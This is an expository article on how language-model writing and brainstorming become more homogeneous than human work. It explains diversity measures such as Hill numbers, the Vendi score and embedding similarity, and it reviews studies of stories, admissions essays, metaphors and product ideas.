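# Homogenization of language-model ideas and creative writing compared with human work

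## What diversity means for a set of texts, and how it is measured

In research on language models, homogenization means that texts in a model-written set are more similar to each other than texts in a comparable set written by people. Because this is a property of the set, a reader who sees only one story or idea cannot notice it. Each one may still be good, even better than what most people would have written.

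In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and had it write the ending 100 times. In Kafka's version, the policeman tells the man to give it up and turns his back. None of the model's endings resembled that. The policeman directs the man to the second street on the left in 50 of them and to the second on the right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. Each of these endings is competent on its own, but someone who reads twenty in a row starts to notice the repetition.

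The repetition lowers set diversity, which is how much the items in a collection differ from one another. Set diversity is separate from originality, since a single text can be original regardless of the other texts in its set. Low set diversity is not always a fault. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) sorts tasks by whether variation serves their purpose. Varied answers are errors if someone asks for the capital of France, but users want variety when they brainstorm. Dhingra notes that in creative writing and brainstorming, convergence on predictable or repetitive answers is commonly called homogenization.

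### A model as a distribution over texts

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling means drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the text ends. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Each prompt therefore defines a distribution over all the answers the model could give, and each answer is one draw from it. The count of 50 in 100 estimates the probability that GPT-4, with this prompt, sends Kafka's traveller to the second left. With 100 draws, the estimate is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

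A setting called temperature, T, reshapes the token probabilities before each draw:

p_T(w) ∝ p(w)^(1/T)

If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Xu and colleagues sampled at 1, reasoning that training tries to match the data at that value. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) also used 1 in *NoveltyBench*, a test of how many different answers models give, and pointed out that most commercial interfaces default to lower temperatures or to a method that cuts off improbable tokens. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled at 0.6. Diversity scores from studies with different settings are therefore not directly comparable.

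Pretraining fits a model to a very large body of text by many writers, producing a base model. Post-training then uses demonstrations, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. This distinction matters for diversity because different samples from a base model can sound like different people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats a base model as a mixture of speakers. In its tests on Reddit dialogues, the instruction-tuned models gave markedly less varied continuations than the base models did.

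Someone might use a model to imitate what people would have produced because sampling from it costs far less than recruiting people. Researchers already commonly use simulated populations. AI safety provides another reason, because some proposals for choosing plans cautiously need a supply of plans like those people would make. One such proposal is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring part of a reference distribution.

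### Which sets to compare

Studies of homogenization compare three different kinds of set, and results for one do not carry over to another.

Sampling one model many times with the same prompt measures within-model repetition, or how concentrated that model's distribution of answers is. This matters to a user who regenerates an answer several times, or to a company that serves the same model to many customers. Sampling a single model cannot show whether another model would give the answers it leaves out.

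To measure between-model convergence, researchers give one prompt to several models and compare the answers. Pooling the answers restores variety if each model repeats something different, but does little if they all favour the same answers. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested pooling with a verbal fluency test, in which people name words that begin with a given letter. Across 1,000 simulated groups drawn from several models, the average group produced 179 distinct words, against 476 for the human group, from about the same total number of words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, the most varied model in the pool, had produced 226 on its own. Naming words is quite different from storytelling, but the result shows that combining several models does not necessarily produce as much variety as a group of people.

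The remaining comparison is between many people who each work with a model and people who work without one. Each user writes a prompt, picks among the answers and edits them, so the final set reflects human choices as well as the model's distribution. The final texts can still overlap. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School found such overlap when they reanalysed existing experimental data. In one of the experiments, people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan, and nine participants using ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. This kind of study can show what happens to the work people hand in, but it cannot separate the model's own narrowness from the way people used it.

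Any claim about homogenization also needs human work for comparison. Researchers usually compare a hundred samples from one model with one answer from each of a hundred people, rather than a hundred answers from one person. Repeated answers from one person would be hard to interpret, because people remember their earlier answers and avoid them, or get bored, while every run of a model starts afresh.

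So the human and model texts differ in more than who wrote them. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) makes this criticism of a text annotation study in which crowd workers, trained annotators and a language model all applied the same codebooks. The study found that the model was more consistent, but it measured the model's agreement between two runs of one prompt and human agreement between two different people.

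Whether the asymmetry is unfair depends on what the comparison is used to show. It is weak evidence that a model is less inventive than an individual writer, because a novelist who had to start the same story afresh every morning, with no memory of the day before, might also repeat herself a good deal. But it is the right comparison for judging whether a model can stand in for a population, because it measures exactly the diversity lost when a hundred samples replace a hundred people. Pretraining gives another reason to accept it. The training text has many authors, and a model that matched it perfectly would on each draw behave as if it had picked an author and then a text, so its outputs should vary as much as people's do.

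Instead of sampling a model repeatedly, researchers can also ask it to state how human answers would be distributed. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments that both people and models can take, compares such a stated distribution with ten repeated runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the vast majority of the experiments, the stated distribution was closer to the human one than the repeated runs were. A model may therefore contain information about human variety that its samples don't show.

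The human group can be narrow as well. In *NoveltyBench*, the eight people who answered each prompt were the paper's authors, all at one institution, so Zhang and colleagues treat the variety of those answers as a lower bound on human diversity. Most of the leading models they tested still fell below it.

### Counting ideas

Suppose we sort the answers in two pools by the idea each expresses and consider only each idea's share. Pool A contains ten ideas at 10% each. Pool B contains one idea at 80% and twenty more at 1% each. B is more diverse by a count of distinct ideas, with 21 to A's 10. But two people who each draw a random answer from B will get the same idea about 64% of the time (0.8² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.642), compared with 10% of the time for A.

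The effective number of ideas takes the shares into account. It is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same Shannon entropy, H, as the observed shares pᵢ:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

effective number = exp(H)

For Pool A, H is ln 10, or 2.30, and the effective number is 10. In Pool B, the common idea contributes 0.8 × 0.223 = 0.179 to the entropy, and the twenty rare ones contribute 20 × 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.921. The sum is 1.10, and its exponential is about 3.0, so on this measure Pool B is about as diverse as a pool of three equally common ideas.

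Ecologists, who have the same problem with species, use a whole family of such measures, the Hill numbers:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much weight common ideas get. At q = 0 the formula gives the number of distinct ideas, as q approaches 1 it gives the effective number above, and at q = 2 it gives one divided by the probability that two draws match.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
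| Distinct ideas (q = 0) | 10 | 21 |
| Effective number of ideas (q = 1) | 10 | 3.0 |
| Inverse of the match probability (q = 2) | 10 | 1.6 |
| Share of the most common idea | 10% | 80% |
| Distinct ideas expected in 10 draws | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Distinct ideas expected in 100 draws | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Which row matters most depends on how the pool will be used. A is better for someone who will draw ten answers and choose one. Someone who can draw thousands and screen them all is likely to find the twenty rare ideas in B, so the plain count is more relevant in that case. A count is hard to interpret without the number of draws, because the ranking of the pools reverses between 10 draws and 100, as the last two rows show.

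Pools with clearly different distributions of ideas can have the same effective number. A pool split equally among three ideas scores 3.0, the same as B. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore interpret the effective number together with the share of the modal (most common) idea. Neither figure shows which ideas are in the pool. A model could produce ten equally common ideas that no person would have had, or miss half of the ideas people do have. Detecting this requires measuring coverage, which is how much of the range of human ideas a source produces with usable probability. To measure coverage, researchers need a set of human ideas to compare with the source's, idea by idea.

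Sorting answers by idea involves judgment. The Kafka endings contain very few ideas if "the policeman gives directions" counts as one, and more if left and right count separately. Answers that contain several ideas cause a different problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from fifteen models, and 132 of the answers listed several metaphors although the prompt asked for one. The effective number was 6.23 when every listed metaphor was counted, but 1.86 among the answers that gave only one. Dhingra likewise distinguishes variety across separate responses from several perspectives within one response. A measure that mixes the two can make a repetitive model look varied.

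### Comparing wording and meaning

Sorting thousands of texts by hand is slow, so most studies compute diversity from the texts themselves. The oldest measures compare wording. One divides the number of different word sequences of a given length by the total number of such sequences. Another, Self-BLEU, scores how much each text's word sequences overlap with those of the others. Text length distorts such ratios because longer texts reuse more of their common words, and paraphrases of the same idea count as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues show that wording measures can mislead. On a set of creative-writing prompts, a post-trained model's texts were more varied in wording but more similar in meaning than those of its base model. A wording measure that corrects for the expected number of distinct sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the post-trained version, while a measure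 of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Measures of meaning usually rest on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors: it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Mean pairwise similarity is the average over all pairs in a set of n texts with embeddings eᵢ:

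s̄ = 2 / (n(n−1)) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Many papers report the complement, 1 − s̄, as mean pairwise distance.

Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, is the expected distance between two random draws from the set:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

With cosine distance and equal weights, Q carries the same information as the mean similarity, since Q = ((n−1)/n) × (1 − s̄). The factor (n−1)/n arises because Q includes the zero distance from each text to itself. Q has the advantage that it can be split into within-model and between-model parts. If all vectors have length 1 and each model contributes the same number of texts, Q for the whole pool equals the average Q within the models plus the average squared distance of the models' mean vectors from the overall mean. Schaeffer and colleagues report Q at the within-model, between-model and pooled scales for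 this reason.

An average over pairs changes little when rare ideas disappear. If the distance is 1 between answers with different ideas and 0 between answers with the same idea, Q is 0.90 for Pool A and 0.358 for Pool B. Replacing B's twenty rare ideas with a single idea at 20% cuts the number of ideas from 21 to 2 but lowers Q only to 0.320. The effective number falls more sharply, from 3.0 to 1.6. Averages also respond less to added ideas when a pool is already diverse, as *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) demonstrates. With m equally common and wholly different ideas, Q is 1 − 1/m, so going from two ideas to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, while going from fifty to a hundred raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

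The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed as a remedy, carries the effective number over to texts that nobody has sorted. It starts from the table K of all pairwise similarities, with 1 on the diagonal. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, so that they can play the part that the shares play in the entropy formula:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

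Each eigenvalue is roughly the weight of one independent direction in which the texts lie. When all n texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. When all are completely dissimilar, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with a score of v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples. If similarity is 1 within an idea and 0 between ideas, the score equals the effective number of ideas, so Pools A and B again get 10 and 3.0. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers. Ordinary Hill numbers need known shares and treat any two species as equally different, whereas the Vendi versions derive both the shares and the differences from the similarities.

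*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates diversity into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). In these terms, Pool B has more variety than Pool A but less balance. The researchers tested 21 embedding-based measures on series of datasets with 10,000 items each, changing one component at a time and checking whether each measure ranked the datasets in the right order.

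No measure responded to only one component of diversity. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used, did well on simulated data, but on sentences from Wikipedia its rank correlation with the true order fell to about half. On the same sentences, the Vendi score's correlation averaged 0.77, and that of the best measure, Graph Entropy, averaged 0.88. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all.

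That advice deserves some caution here. The test used only single sentences, ten thousand from an encyclopedia on up to fifty topics, whereas a study of creative writing might compare fifty stories written to one prompt. The embedding model also affected which measure looked good. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. An embedding built to capture style did not register differences in meaning at all.

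### Judging whether two answers are the same

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure diversity more as a reader would judge it. They call two answers functionally equivalent if someone who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names does not count as a new story. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. To count the distinct answers in a sample, the program takes them in order, compares each with one random member of every group found so far, and starts a new group if none matches. The score, distinct_k, is the number of groups among k answers.

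Zhang and colleagues combine it with quality in a companion measure. Each answer gets a quality mark uᵢ from 1 to 10, repeats get zero, and later answers count for less because the user may have stopped reading:

utility_k = (1−p)/(1−p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) uᵢ, summed over the answers that open a new group

They set p, the chance that the user asks for another answer, to 0.8.

A 21% error rate affects such a count more than it affects a single pair. If errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, the classifier would wrongly put a new answer into one of five existing groups about 69% of the time. Real errors are probably less independent, so that figure is probably too high, but it suggests that the classifier shrinks the differences in score between very varied sets. The score also ignores how many answers each group contains, so ten answers in two groups score two whether they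 split nine to one or five to five.

Asking a large language model to judge sameness avoids training a classifier, at the price of some circularity, because such judges favour text that resembles their own. Xu and colleagues did rely on GPT-4 as the judge for their measure of repeated plots, after checking that its verdicts correlated well with human ones. They cut a story into segments, have the model write K alternative continuations from each earlier point j, and record the share pᵢⱼ of continuations in which the plot of segment i turns up again. The segment's Sui Generis score is a weighted average of the surprise:

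SGᵢ = Σ λ^j (−ln pᵢⱼ) / Σ λ^j, with j running from 1 to i−1 and λ < 1

Repetition from an early point in the story counts most, because little before that point would have suggested the repeated event. The measure finds repeated events that comparisons of wording or overall embeddings would miss. However, its comparison set always comes from a model. A human story scores high when the model rarely generates a similar plot. The score is therefore evidence about how well the model covers human plots, but it does not show whether human stories differ from one another.

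### Comparison values and human baselines

An average cosine similarity of 0.8 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the similarity one would expect anyway. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a language, and usually a length and a tone, so their embeddings are similar even if the answers have no ideas in common. This baseline is the similarity floor. Schaeffer and colleagues put it at roughly 0.7 for one widely used embedding model, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts.

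A floor that high distorts every score that uses raw cosines. Suppose that answers with the same idea had a similarity of 1 and answers with different ideas 0.7. The average similarity would then be 0.73 in Pool A and 0.89 in Pool B, which understates how different the pools are. The Vendi score would be 3.2 for A and 1.7 for B. It would still rank the pools correctly, but it would no longer count ideas, because Pool A contains ten equally common, entirely separate ones.

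A diversity score needs a reference set with the same number of texts, of similar length, that answer the same prompt and are scored with the same embedding model. The number of texts matters because the Vendi score cannot exceed it and measures that add up distances grow with it. Pairs of texts that express different ideas provide a floor for similarity, but they don't show how often people would give the same answer, which is common on some prompts. Only human answers can show this, and so distinguish a model that imitates people faithfully from one whose diversity has collapsed. For example, most English speakers will complete the phrase "as busy as a" with the same word, and a model that does the same is imitating them well.

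Such answers have become harder to collect because they usually come from paid online crowd workers, who can now paste the task into a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered a small set of crowdsourced answers to three prompts, but left it out of their results because they came to suspect that a majority were model-written.

Contamination distorts some measures more than others. In a hypothetical case, Pool A holds what people would write and Pool B holds the model's answers. B's common idea is one of A's ten, and its rare ideas do not appear in A. If half of the answers in the human set actually come from the model, the share of the most common idea in that set rises from 10% to 45%, and the chance that two answers match rises from 10% to 23%. The effective number only falls from 10 to 9.4, because the model's rare ideas partly offset the concentration. A study that relied on average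 similarity would understate the gap between people and models, and researchers who relied on the effective number might not notice that their baseline was contaminated.

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend attention checks and verifying where each answer came from. Writing the answers in-house, as the *NoveltyBench* team did, also makes clear who wrote them, but the writers are a small and uniform group. Text from before chatbots became common is also free of chatbot output, but models may have seen it in training, and its writers seldom answered the exact prompt being tested.

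## Stories, essays and metaphors written by models and by people

Much of the evidence on stories comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where amateurs post ideas for stories and other users reply with a story. The forum is unusually useful as a human baseline because several people answer the same prompt, researchers can give that prompt to a model unchanged, and the older posts predate chatbots.

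### Stories

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) uses 44 prompts from the forum, with two human stories for each. Every story had 200 to 300 words and at least 100 upvotes, and each pair had to be posted within 15 minutes so that the second writer was unlikely to have copied the first. Ten models then wrote two stories per prompt. Four were leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest were smaller open models.

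To compare the stories, the researchers had annotators read a reference story and two candidates, then decide which candidate's narrative was closer to the reference. If it made no difference who wrote the stories, annotators would choose each source about half the time. Two people judged each of 100 of these triplets and agreed on 86% of them. In seven triplets, the reference and one candidate came from the same model and the other candidate came from a person, and the annotators chose the model's story every time. In 28 others, the model-written candidate came from a different model than the reference, and annotators still chose it in 91% of their judgments.

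A hundred triplets are too few to compare individual models, so Thennal D K and Hatzel automated the judgment and applied it to 53,240 triplets. GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and an embedding model compared these descriptions. The method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time. For most models, it rated the model's own second story as closer to the reference than a competing story in 80% to 90% of cases. When a person wrote the reference, it rated the other human story as closer than a model's only 31% of the time.

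That 31% means that a human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. The human annotators came to the same conclusion in eight of eleven triplets. A possible explanation is geometric. Suppose human stories scatter around a centre at an average squared distance v. The average squared distance between two independent human stories is then 2v, but between a human story and one at the centre it is only v. If a model always wrote the most typical story, its story would therefore be closer to a given human story than a second person's would be in most triplets. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" narrative. The smallest models they tested also repeated themselves, but wrote stories less like the human ones. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) attributes the low diversity of model-written stories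 largely to post-training.

The main weakness is the human sample of 88 popular stories from one forum. Upvotes may favour surprising plots, so the sample may exaggerate how much ordinary writers differ. The comparison is also asymmetric, as described earlier, because it sets one model against two different people.

Xu and colleagues looked for repeated events in stories. They took 50 stories posted on the forum by 2018 and 50 Wikipedia summaries of television episodes from 2023, and had GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3-70B write stories from the same prompts or opening sentences. They divided the stories into about 3,700 segments of 30 or 50 words and sampled 20 alternative continuations from a model at each point in a story. They then gave each segment a Sui Generis score, which is higher the less often those continuations contain the same event.

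In one prompt, a police investigator in 1989 finds a 2016 Toyota Corolla wrapped around a lamp post. In a model-written story, he discovers an unconscious driver in the car and later visits the Caltech laboratory where the man worked. The driver recurs in continuations written from only about the first hundred words, while the laboratory visit recurs only in continuations that start after the story has introduced a missing physicist. Finding the driver therefore counts as less original, because the model produces that event from so little of the story.

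Human-written stories scored significantly higher than either model's stories on both kinds of text. For LLaMA-3, the difference was more than 6 points. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, their scores rose by only 0.6 points on the Wikipedia texts and 1.6 on the forum prompts. So GPT-4 also repeated most of the events that LLaMA-3 repeated.

The size of the difference is harder to interpret than its direction. An event that appears in 10 of 20 continuations contributes 0.7 to the score, and one that appears in only one contributes 3.0. An event that never appears needs a substitute value, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Several segments in a published example score 13.82, which corresponds to a probability of one in a million. Twenty continuations are too few to show that an event is that rare. An event that the model produces 5% of the time has a 36% chance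 of being absent from all 20, and would then contribute 13.8 instead of 3.0. The averages must therefore depend heavily on how many segments contained events that appeared in none of the continuations.

Xu and colleagues encountered this resolution problem in their own work. They built one story by choosing the most unusual of 100 candidates for every segment. It scored as high as human work when they used 20 continuations, but 6.4 points below the human story for the same prompt when they used 100. They also sampled the continuations only from the most likely tokens that together made up half the probability at each step, but sampled the stories without that limit. The limit makes the continuations more alike than the model's unrestricted output, and probably widens the gap between human and model scores.

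Four people also rated how surprising 159 segments were. Their average rating had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the score, which was higher than the correlation between any one rater and the average of the other three. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the result, because if the models had memorised the human stories in training, those stories should have reappeared in the continuations and scored lower. Predictability also depends on the prompt, since prompts that led GPT-4 to write predictable stories tended to have the same effect on people, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

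### College essays

Two stories per prompt can show that a model repeats itself, but not how quickly it stops producing new ideas. Moon, Green and Kushlev (2025), in *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, addressed this with 2,200 college admissions essays in three studies whose hypotheses and analyses they had registered in advance. Applicants wrote the human essays between 2018 and 2022, according to Apeejay News' *AI essays less diverse than student writing*, and GPT-4 wrote its essays from the same prompts.

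The diversity growth rate is the amount of diversity that each additional essay adds to the pool. Each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, and the difference grew as the pool got larger. Apeejay News reports a human advantage of two to eight times across the three studies.

To see why such a gap widens, suppose each essay expresses one idea, people draw at random from 1,000 equally common ideas, and a model draws from 50.

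| Essays so far | Distinct ideas, people | Distinct ideas, model | Chance that the next essay is new, people | Chance that the next essay is new, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 99% | 82% |
| 100 | 95 | 43 | 90% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 50 | 37% | almost 0% |

After ten essays, the human and model sources are hard to tell apart. After a hundred, another human essay is almost seven times as likely as another model essay to add something new. A ratio of growth rates therefore holds only for a particular number of essays, and a teacher who reads ten chatbot essays could easily miss the difference. The gap would widen in this way whenever one source had fewer ideas.

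Moon and colleagues tried to close the diversity gap by changing the model's parameters and prompts. They asked the model to be creative and, as Apeejay News reports, to reason step by step before writing. Individual essays became more original, but the gap remained. A prompt can make every essay more unusual in the same way, which adds little diversity to the set.

AJ Alvero of Cornell University and his colleagues compared the writing style of more than 150,000 admissions essays with that of over 25,000 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that the models' essays were less varied, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Admissions Essays Align with Privileged Male Writing Patterns*.

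Admissions essays are a hard test for a model, though, because applicants draw on their own, different lives, while GPT-4 must invent a life from the prompt. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing information. The models used are also several generations old.

### Metaphors from simulated writers

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, used short metaphors to test whether giving a model the backgrounds of many different people makes its answers about as varied as theirs. It should, if missing information is the whole explanation for the model's lack of variety. They recruited 644 people online, about half of them native English speakers and the rest speakers of 34 other languages. Each participant wrote four metaphors in the fixed form "It feels like …", followed by a reason, for their most boring class,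 the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or series they had seen and the messiest room they had lived in.

One group wrote without AI. A second group received suggested metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphors but got suggestions for the explanation. The survey ended a session when the participant switched browser tabs a second time, which ended 24 sessions in the group without AI. Some participants may still have used a chatbot on their phones, but this would have made the human writing less varied and the models look better by comparison.

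Dong and Yakura then wrote a persona prompt for each participant, giving the person's age, gender, ethnicity, native language, education, income, social standing, politics and experience with AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27b and OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini each took on every persona and answered the same four questions. To measure diversity, they embedded each metaphor without its explanation and computed its cosine similarity to the average embedding of the other metaphors in the same pool for the same question.

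| Pool | Average similarity to the centre |
|---|---|
| Non-native speakers without AI | 0.398 |
| Native speakers without AI | 0.421 |
| Writers who received GPT-4o's metaphors | 0.457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, personas using their native languages | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all in English | 0.559 |
| Qwen3.5-27b, all in English | 0.568 |
| GPT-4o mini, personas using their native languages | 0.606 |
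| GPT-4o mini, all in English | 0.698 |

The English values for Claude and Qwen are calculated from the differences that Dong and Yakura report. Every simulated pool was more uniform than every human one, including the pool of people who had taken suggestions from GPT-4o. The human baseline can shift with recruitment, as native and non-native speakers differed by about 0.02. The gap between the human writers without AI and the best English simulation is about six times as large.

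Dong and Yakura state that Claude, their strongest simulation, recovered 75.3% of the diversity of the pool written without AI. This matches the ratio of the average distances from the centre, about 0.44 for Claude and 0.59 for people, so it doesn't mean that Claude produced three quarters of the human ideas. The percentage also depends on the measure. In a large pool of vectors of length 1, the mean pairwise similarity is approximately the square of the average similarity to the centre, which gives about 0.17 for people and 0.31 for Claude. By mean pairwise distance, Claude would recover about 83%, although the average pair of its metaphors is nearly twice as similar as the average human pair.

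In a second set of simulations, the personas of non-native speakers who had worked with the AI in their own language also wrote in that language, then translated the result into English. This made the output of all three models more varied, GPT-4o mini's most of all, but none reached the human range.

Raising the temperature also increased diversity, until similarity levelled off at around 0.50, still 0.04 above the most uniform human pool. The researchers could test temperatures up to 2.0 only for GPT-4o mini and Qwen, because Claude's could not go above 1.0. At 2.0, GPT-4o mini's similarity fell below that plateau, but 14.3% of its words were gibberish and more than a quarter of its answers broke the required format.

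The study measured fluency as perplexity, which is how improbable a text is as calculated by GPT-2, an older model. Original writing can also have high perplexity, so a rise alone is weak evidence that the writing got worse. In this study, though, the human metaphors were more varied than the simulated ones and had lower perplexity. The simulations approached human diversity only where their perplexity rose.

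A persona of this kind may include that someone is 31, has a graduate degree and uses AI every week, but it leaves out personal memories, such as drinking sour milk at his grandmother's house. The participants were asked about things that had happened to them, so the experiment tests whether demographic details can replace a population. It does not test whether a long biography would work better. It also provides little evidence about the quality of individual simulated metaphors, because the 351 human evaluators rated only metaphors from the three human groups. The simulations were not preregistered, and the work is a preprint about one very short task.

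### Short answers to general prompts

Many everyday requests need no personal memories. NoveltyBench consists of 100 prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote and 1,000 that they selected from real conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts they wrote include requests for a riddle, an African capital, the roll of an imaginary 20-sided die and the best car to buy in 2023.

The classifier learned what counts as distinct only from pairs of model outputs. It may be less reliable on the eight human answers to each handwritten prompt, because people often replied with a single word while the models wrote sentences. Its accuracy is also uncertain, since the paper reports 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix.

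The difference is clear from the answers even without a classifier. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, the eight people suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five answers from GPT-4o were three versions of "Silver Mist", plus "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". The people also recommended eight different cars, while GPT-4o chose the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. The die rolls were an exception. GPT-4o's five rolls all fell between 13 and 17, but the human rolls were also far from random, with five of the eight at 17 or above.

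Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 models ten times per prompt. GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Much smaller models gave more, with 5.7 for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 6.7 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. But variety alone doesn't make a model useful. On the measure that also counts quality, Llama 3.2 1B scored only 2.8 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.3. Gemma 2 2B scored highest of all the models, at 4.6.

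These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer models in the study by Thennal D K and Hatzel still wrote very similar stories, but the two studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot show whether the gap has grown or shrunk. The gap also depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found roughly human levels of diversity when a model could see its earlier answers and had to give a different one each time.

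### Mixed and contrary results

Some comparisons find that models' writing varies as much as people's, or more. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college with the same number written by GPT-5-mini from the same instructions and source material. GPT-5 then rated each essay three times on several aspects of its structure, from 1 to 5. The table gives the mean ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

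| Aspect | Students | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Structural originality | 1.51 (0.49) | 2.01 (0.11) |
| Cohesion | 2.64 (0.47) | 4.11 (0.30) |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | 2.84 (0.39) | 3.76 (0.35) |
| Number and integration of perspectives | 1.62 (0.51) | 2.51 (0.58) |
| Depth of argument | 2.13 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.35) |

The model's essays were extremely uniform in organisation, and most must have been rated about 2 for originality. But they varied more than the students' essays in depth of argument and in how perspectives were handled.

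These ratings measure something different from what the other studies measured. Two essays can argue equally deeply for opposite conclusions, or make the same points at different depths, so a wider spread of ratings doesn't imply a wider range of ideas. The students' wider spread in cohesion also partly reflects differences in skill, since some essays were fragmented and full of grammatical errors, and little is lost when that kind of variation disappears. Human readers also need to confirm the results, because a model from the same family produced the ratings.

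Thennal D K and Hatzel review studies of novelty that directly contradict each other. Lu and colleagues (2025) counted word sequences that do not occur in existing text and found that professional authors scored 66.2% higher than models. Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure and found that post-trained models exceeded the average human baseline. Both studies measured how original the texts were, not how much they differed from one another, so the second result is not evidence against homogenization.

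The diversity of wording and the diversity of ideas can also change in opposite directions. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity*, people who wrote their own metaphors and took only the explanations from GPT-4o produced a pool about as diverse as that of people without AI. When Dong and Yakura embedded the explanations along with the metaphors, this pool became significantly more uniform, so the convergence was in the expression rather than the underlying images. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, report the reverse for personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. After the release of ChatGPT, the wording of the statements became more varied and their ideas less varied. The two results are compatible if it matters who supplies the ideas, since the metaphor writers had to come up with their own while the applicants could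 ask ChatGPT what to write about.

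## Brainstormed ideas from models and from people

Someone who brainstorms usually keeps only one or two ideas, so repetition matters only if it makes the best ideas worse or leaves out something useful. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. The task was to invent a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less, and the quality of such ideas is fairly easy to measure.

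The human ideas came from an MBA course at an American university in 2021. Fifty students proposed several hundred products, and the researchers drew 200 of them at random. GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas from the same instructions and another 100 after seeing six student ideas that had done well in earlier courses. It wrote ten ideas at a time, and each time it was shown its earlier ideas or summaries of them and told not to repeat them. Its ideas should therefore be more varied than independent samples.

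The 2021 date matters because ChatGPT had not yet been released, but some of the ideas may have been written later. One published example, a strap for carrying large water bottles, reads like a student's work and begins "In 2023". If some students did use a chatbot, the measured gap is probably smaller than the true one.

### Quality, pitching and novelty

Two hundred Americans of college age rated how likely they were to buy the products, on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to percentages. Each idea received about 20 ratings. Purchase intent averaged 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for ideas GPT-4 generated without examples and 49.3% for those it generated with examples. Adjusted for differences between raters, GPT-4's advantage over the students was 5.9 percentage points without examples (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 8.8) and 8.9 points with them (6.0 to 11.9). The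 difference between the two sets of GPT-4 ideas could be due to chance.

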